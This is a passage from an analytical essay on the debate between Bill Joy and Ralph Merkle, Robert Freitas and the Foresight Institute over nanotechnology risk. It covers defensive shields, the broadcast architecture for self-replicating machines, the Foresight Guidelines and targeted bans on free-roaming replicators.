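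Merkle did not discuss these drawbacks in the article. Joy did admit that verifying relinquishment would reduce privacy, and his scheme would have been at least as intrusive as Merkle's because it covered research as well as weapons. The loss of privacy therefore favours neither proposal, but it weakens the impression that Merkle's would leave people free while Joy's would not. Both required someone to monitor laboratories, and they differed over what to look for and whether the rest of the work could continue.

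### Joy's objection to a shield

Joy thought that defence was at a disadvantage for a more basic reason. He told Walker that attackers have the advantage with nuclear weapons because "defense has to be perfect". Defenders would also have to stop every engineered virus, including those they had never seen, which he considered impossible. Simple arithmetic supports his view if one failure is enough for disaster, since a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks has an 87 percent chance of missing at least one out of 200.

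The natural reply is that a single failure of defence need not be catastrophic. Moravec's talk at the Stanford symposium compared society's defences to an immune system, which evolved only after pathogens had appeared. He expected defences against engineered diseases to develop the same way. A disease might do "considerable damage", but then a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had created it. Immune systems are far from perfect, yet most people survive most infections. But Moravec's reply depends on the first attack leaving enough people, and enough time, to mobilise. That is plausible for a disease that spreads over months, but much less so for gray goo as Drexler described it, which could destroy the biosphere in days.

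Freitas and Merkle used fire as their model. A household extinguisher deals with a burning pan, sprinklers and the local fire department deal with larger fires, and thousands of firefighters with bulldozers and helicopters deal with a forest fire. They predicted that the emergency response to nanotechnology accidents would be "no less extensive" and equally effective. Layers of defence help because a fire has to get past all of them. But fire brigades learned their work over centuries of fires that burned out or stopped at a river. Nobody designs a fire to get past sprinklers, so the comparison supports their claim about accidents much better than any claim about deliberate attacks.

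Joy also feared the shield, and his *Wired* essay had warned that Drexler's immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. Freitas argued in 2000 that countermeasures against replicators should be feasible with significant effort. Joy then called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, attributes the quote to Joy's article in the Summer 2000 issue of *New Perspectives Quarterly*.

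Freitas and Merkle replied that if nobody could develop defences, attackers would face no "effective countermeasures" and would get what they wanted. This is close to a truism, and Joy could have accepted it, because he claimed that the countermeasure might be as bad as the attack. To answer him, they needed to show that a shield can be safe, or at least that it would remove more danger than it added.

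Whether a shield against dangerous replicators is worth its own risk depends on how likely an attack is. A shield only adds risk if nobody else has such replicators, but even a rather dangerous shield could be worth using if a hostile group is about to release them. Joy focused mostly on the shield's risk because he hoped that relinquishment would keep attackers from ever existing. Freitas and Merkle focused mostly on the attack, since they were sure that a ban would fail. Their disagreement with Joy about shields therefore comes largely from their disagreement about bans.

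Joy's objection is strongest against shields made of machines that roam the biosphere permanently, copy themselves and choose their own targets, because such machines would have most of the abilities that make gray goo frightening. A network of detectors could not consume anything, and a stockpile of defensive machines that cannot replicate would be far less likely to run out of control. The machines might also work only under central control, as in the broadcast architecture that Merkle mentioned at Stanford. These safer shields would probably be slower or weaker than the one Joy had in mind, and Freitas and Merkle did not say how much protection these shields would give.

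Gray goo may also be the wrong attack to plan for. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology judged that it had essentially no military value and only limited value to terrorists, though somebody might use it for blackmail. Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix wrote in 2004 that other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, and that the danger belonged with "military competition and arms control". A shield against replicators would not stop two countries from making missiles by the million. Joy had called an arms race in the new technologies perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be so hard to end. Although Merkle did not mention this use, his surveillance system could also check whether countries were keeping an agreement not to start an arms race, if it were able to detect a build-up.

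## Safer designs and the Foresight Institute's reaction

The rest of Merkle's reply to Joy was mostly about accidents. He argued that engineers could build self-replicating machines that couldn't replicate uncontrollably, mainly by storing the machines' plans outside them. The Foresight Institute recommended this design, the broadcast architecture, in the Foresight Guidelines of June 2000. The Guidelines also forbade some machines, which brought Merkle and his colleagues closer to Joy than their attacks on relinquishment suggest.

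### Machines without plans

Most early schemes for self-replicating machines put a complete set of plans inside the machine. Freitas and Merkle give as examples the mathematician John von Neumann's designs, the lunar factories that engineers proposed to NASA in 1980, and Drexler's assembler of 1986. Living things also carry their own plans. But the NASA study had already noticed that a factory on the Moon did not need them, because workers on Earth could send it the information. The broadcast architecture applies the same idea to molecular machines:

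1. A central computer stores the plans and breaks them down into very simple instructions.
2. It broadcasts the instructions one at a time to a huge number of tiny constructors. Drexler suggested in 1992 that changes in pressure could carry the signal.
3. Each constructor carries out the instruction and waits for the next one, without keeping a copy of the plans.
4. After enough instructions, each constructor has built another constructor, which responds to the same broadcast.
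5. If the broadcast stops, the constructors stop too.

Freitas and Merkle compared the broadcast architecture to a living cell. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, simpler structures that follow the messages to build proteins. The comparison explains the division of labour but not the safety, which requires the central computer to stay outside the part that replicates. A cell carries its nucleus with it and copies it when it divides, so it can multiply without outside instructions. That may be why Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the architecture impossible in biology, even though Freitas and Merkle had found a version of it in the cell.

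Freitas and Merkle claimed three advantages for the design: its replicating part can be smaller and simpler, its operators can quickly switch it to building something new, and it is "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot work alone. The first two give companies commercial reasons to choose the safer design, which helps if, as Joy feared, companies are in too much of a hurry to be careful.

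Drexler's example from 1986, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, shows what the design is meant to prevent. Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals and placing a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy also makes copies, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, to 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion. If the machines depend on a broadcast and the operator cuts it after five hours, the number stops at 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

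The operator has to notice a problem to cut the signal, but a constructor that leaks out of the factory stops even if nobody notices, because it no longer receives instructions. Some constructors would malfunction, and if one in a billion did, about 69 of the 68 billion would be faulty. Even these would have no plans, no computer to read them and no equipment for digesting whatever they found outdoors, and a single fault could not supply all of that. Designers could also make the machines depend on an artificial "vitamin", a material that does not exist in nature. These design features are a strong answer to the fear that ordinary factory machines might turn into gray goo by accident.

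It is a much weaker answer to deliberate abuse, as Merkle recognised. He was due to lead a session on safe designs at a Foresight meeting in May 2000. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) says in its description of the session that the broadcast architecture and similar methods can "effectively eliminate" accidental gray goo, but that weapons "pose greater uncertainties" and will require active countermeasures.

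### Hijacked signals and dangerous machines

Mike Linksvayer, who listened to the Stanford symposium, doubted that the broadcast architecture made machines easier to control. He wrote that if they accept broadcast instructions and have security bugs, someone can broadcast bad instructions to them. Billy Brown (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, replied that the design needs far fewer complex control systems, so engineers can build more redundancy into each one. Redundancy protects well against breakdowns, but an attacker who captured the central computer would control every machine that received its signal.

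The Guidelines recommended encrypting the instructions. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found this the most interesting idea in the document because viruses constantly hijack the machinery of living cells. Viruses do this partly by feeding their own instructions to the ribosomes, so the comparison with ribosomes also shows the design's weakness.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because an attacker could record the encrypted instructions for making a copy and play them back without understanding them. To prevent this, each constructor would have to check that a message was new and came from an authorised sender. Cryptographers know how to do this, but the check requires some memory and computing inside the constructor, which broadcasting was meant to remove. The ability to switch quickly to building something new makes constructors useful to a manufacturer,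 but a hijacker could use it too. The most dangerous instruction would be to build a different machine that carried its own plans.

A safe design does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one, so an attacker might not need to hijack anything. Freitas and Merkle acknowledged that nanotechnology-based manufacturing systems can be made safe but "could also be made dangerous", and that someone might still build free-roaming replicators even though they are unnecessary. They proposed banning only the most dangerous systems and regulating the rest more lightly, according to risk.

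They argued that society already treats most technologies this way. Anyone can buy a mild painkiller, a doctor has to prescribe stronger drugs, and the law bans some narcotics. Anyone can fly a kite, but treaties limit intercontinental missiles to a handful of countries. These examples show that society can regulate technologies by risk and control missiles without giving up aviation. They are less reassuring about the most dangerous machines, because society can survive some illegal drug use but might not survive a single illegal replicator. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but governments control them partly by controlling fissionable material. Jacobstein (2006) pointed out in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is readily available.

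### The Foresight Guidelines

The main author of the Foresight Institute's Guidelines, Neil Jacobstein, was chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation that worked closely with Foresight. The Guidelines were not originally a response to Joy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1999 | Merkle, Drexler, Jacobstein, Peterson, Reynolds and seven others agree on a draft at a workshop in Monterey, California |
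| May and November 1999 | Jacobstein leads discussions of the draft |
| June 1999 | Merkle attaches a draft to his testimony to Congress |
| April 2000 | *Wired* publishes Joy's essay |
| April–May 2000 | Freitas reviews the draft, and Merkle and Jacobstein revise it |
| May 2000 | Joy takes part in a discussion of version 3.6 |
| June 14, 2000 | Foresight publishes version 3.7 |

The workshop took place more than a year before Joy's essay, and Drexler had described the broadcast architecture in 1992. But the workshop's members were still debating whether the Guidelines were ready for wide publication when the essay appeared. The essay probably hastened their decision, and the final revisions came after it.

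The firmest rule in version 3.7 is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the others are recommendations. Designers should make machines depend on an artificial fuel, an artificial vitamin or a broadcast, and could program them to stop working after a certain date. Replicating systems should generate audit trails so investigators can trace where copies came from.

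Under the Guidelines, any machine that carries its own plans should encrypt them so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. An error in ordinary plans might produce a slightly different machine that still works, and a long series of such errors could allow the machines to evolve. If the plans are scrambled, the faulty copy fails. This rule shows that the Guidelines did not require the broadcast architecture, since a machine that relied on it would have no plans on board to encrypt.

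Under the Guidelines, anyone could have a product unless it threatened global security, but developers should restrict the tools for developing products, whenever possible, to "responsible actors" who had agreed to follow the Guidelines. Joy's position was quite close to this. He had told Salon that he could tolerate many companies having dangerous technology but not every individual.

Merkle's employer, Zyvex, became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the company's president, Jim Von Ehr, said that even military agencies should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work, and that he was pleased two of his senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped prepare them. The endorsement shows that a nanotechnology company was willing to accept the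 rules publicly, but Zyvex's own employees had helped write them, and the company had no assembler to apply them to. Jacobstein later admitted that discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult" among the organisations he hoped would adopt the Guidelines.

The Guidelines relied on a precedent from biotechnology. In the 1970s, biologists accepted rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and private companies followed the rules voluntarily. In 2009, Lewis observed in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* that nobody had documented any harm to public health from this work, and that the scientists who had expected little risk turned out to be right. So the precedent shows that researchers will obey voluntary rules, but it hardly tests whether such rules can prevent a catastrophe.

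The Guidelines also briefly influenced legislation. A 2003 bill in the US House of Representatives drew on them and would have required a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, encryption and defences. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing.

### How Joy's critics received him

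Christine Peterson expected the Stanford symposium to become heated. In the message that Engelbart forwarded, she asked the institute's friends to "do our part to keep the tone friendly". Foresight then welcomed Joy to its gathering in Palo Alto on May 19–21, 2000. In April, Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, passed on an announcement that named Joy among the people coming. Joy also appears on Foresight's page of photographs from the event.

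The list of sessions named Joy as a tentative "catalyst" for one on trust and security, where participants were to discuss whether people working on human-level AI should take the Hippocratic oath. This does not establish that he led it. There is better evidence that he joined the discussion of the Guidelines, whose published history credits him with "several constructive suggestions". One was to require developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 weakened this to a possible insurance discount for companies that followed the rules.

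On its news site, the Foresight Institute announced Merkle's *Ubiquity* interview under a headline about why relinquishment "can't work". It also publicised a reply to Joy by the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who thought people were too bad at judging technology's consequences to decide in advance what to give up. But when Merkle drew attention to Joy's remarks on the threat powerful individuals posed to everyone else's liberty, the institute's editor commented, "OK, he has a point here."

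Pat Gratton, a Foresight supporter, borrowed the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between commercial people and "guardians" and found virtually no guardians at a Foresight gathering. Gratton thought the members were therefore likely to overlook concerns that would come naturally to a guardian, and to be unprepared when they took their ideas to the public. This was one supporter's impression, but it is a fair warning about rules drafted by people who wanted the technology to succeed.

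Freitas went further than the Guidelines. In the month Joy's essay appeared, he called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that could forage for themselves. He made the proposal in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), and exempted software simulations and biological research, which had its own rules. The Foresight Institute's *thinking about nanotech accidents* advised people coming to the May gathering to read or skim the paper first.

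The moratorium would have affected researchers very little in 2000, because nobody could build such a machine. Some nanotechnology enthusiasts opposed it anyway. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, asked why they should call attention to themselves and risk "a ban on all nanotechnology". The objection was tactical, but targeted bans do have this problem, since legislators might prohibit more than the machines experts wanted to ban.

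### Doing without replicators

By 2004 Drexler thought that manufacturers would not need small self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which he wrote with Chris Phoenix. They proposed a desktop-sized factory based on a scheme of Merkle's, in which machines join molecular parts into progressively larger ones. Each machine would be fixed in place and inert if removed. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) adds that the whole factory would need purified raw materials and would be no more mobile than a printer.

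This approach answers the fear of accidents better than the broadcast architecture does, because there are no free-floating replicators to control. If honest manufacturers have no use for free-roaming replicators, a government can also ban them without sacrificing useful products, and inspectors who find one have good reason to be suspicious. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator was feasible and right.

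Kurzweil was less sure that society could do without replicators. According to Lewis, Kurzweil thought any immune system against malicious replicators would itself need to replicate. Martine Rothblatt, who had criticised the Guidelines in a 2005 lecture, proposed giving an international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators. If Kurzweil was right, a complete ban would weaken the defences Merkle wanted, and some trusted group would need an exemption.

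The Foresight Institute adopted much of Phoenix and Drexler's argument in version 4 of the Guidelines, also in 2004. It rewrote the rules as scorecards that let developers, industry bodies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each point, including whether their manufacturing designs avoided self-replicating machines altogether. Self-assessment may help a careful company find its weaknesses, but careless or hostile companies can ignore their scores. In version 6, of April 2006, Jacobstein acknowledges that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" can get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Lewis still called version 6 the current version in 2009, and Foresight keeps it in its online archive, marked as a draft.

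### How much targeted bans concede

Kurzweil called this approach "fine-grained" relinquishment. He rejected Joy's proposal to give up broad fields such as nanotechnology, but he supported giving up machines that could replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carried their own replication codes, which was stricter than the Guidelines. He thought he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define what was forbidden.

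Targeted bans concede Joy's principle that people should refrain from building some machines because they are too dangerous, even if somebody else might build them. The Guidelines endorsed no treaty, but in 2004 Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international sanctions against any replicator that was not inherently safe. They still disagreed with Joy that people should limit the pursuit of knowledge. Under a targeted ban, researchers could continue to study molecular manufacturing, simulate dangerous replicators and develop defences against them.

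Merkle's 99.99 percent argument also applies to targeted bans, since the developers who ignore a ban on free-roaming replicators are the ones who will build them. The Guidelines make the same argument against bans on nanotechnology as a whole, in almost the same words that Merkle used in *Ubiquity* two weeks later. Version 3.7 states that such a ban "would result" in development by those who evaded it. By version 4, this had become "could result", which is easier to defend.

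Merkle's side could reply that a violation of a targeted ban does less damage, because responsible laboratories would still be working on defences. That is a real advantage over a total ban, but a targeted ban could also be easier to violate. A laboratory that defied a total ban would have to develop molecular manufacturing largely by itself, whereas one that defied a targeted ban could start with tools others had developed legally and might have only the last few steps left. Those steps could still be hard, since a free-roaming replicator needs a good deal of equipment that a factory machine does not. The protection a targeted ban gives therefore depends on how difficult those steps are and on whether developers can stop others from taking their most capable tools.
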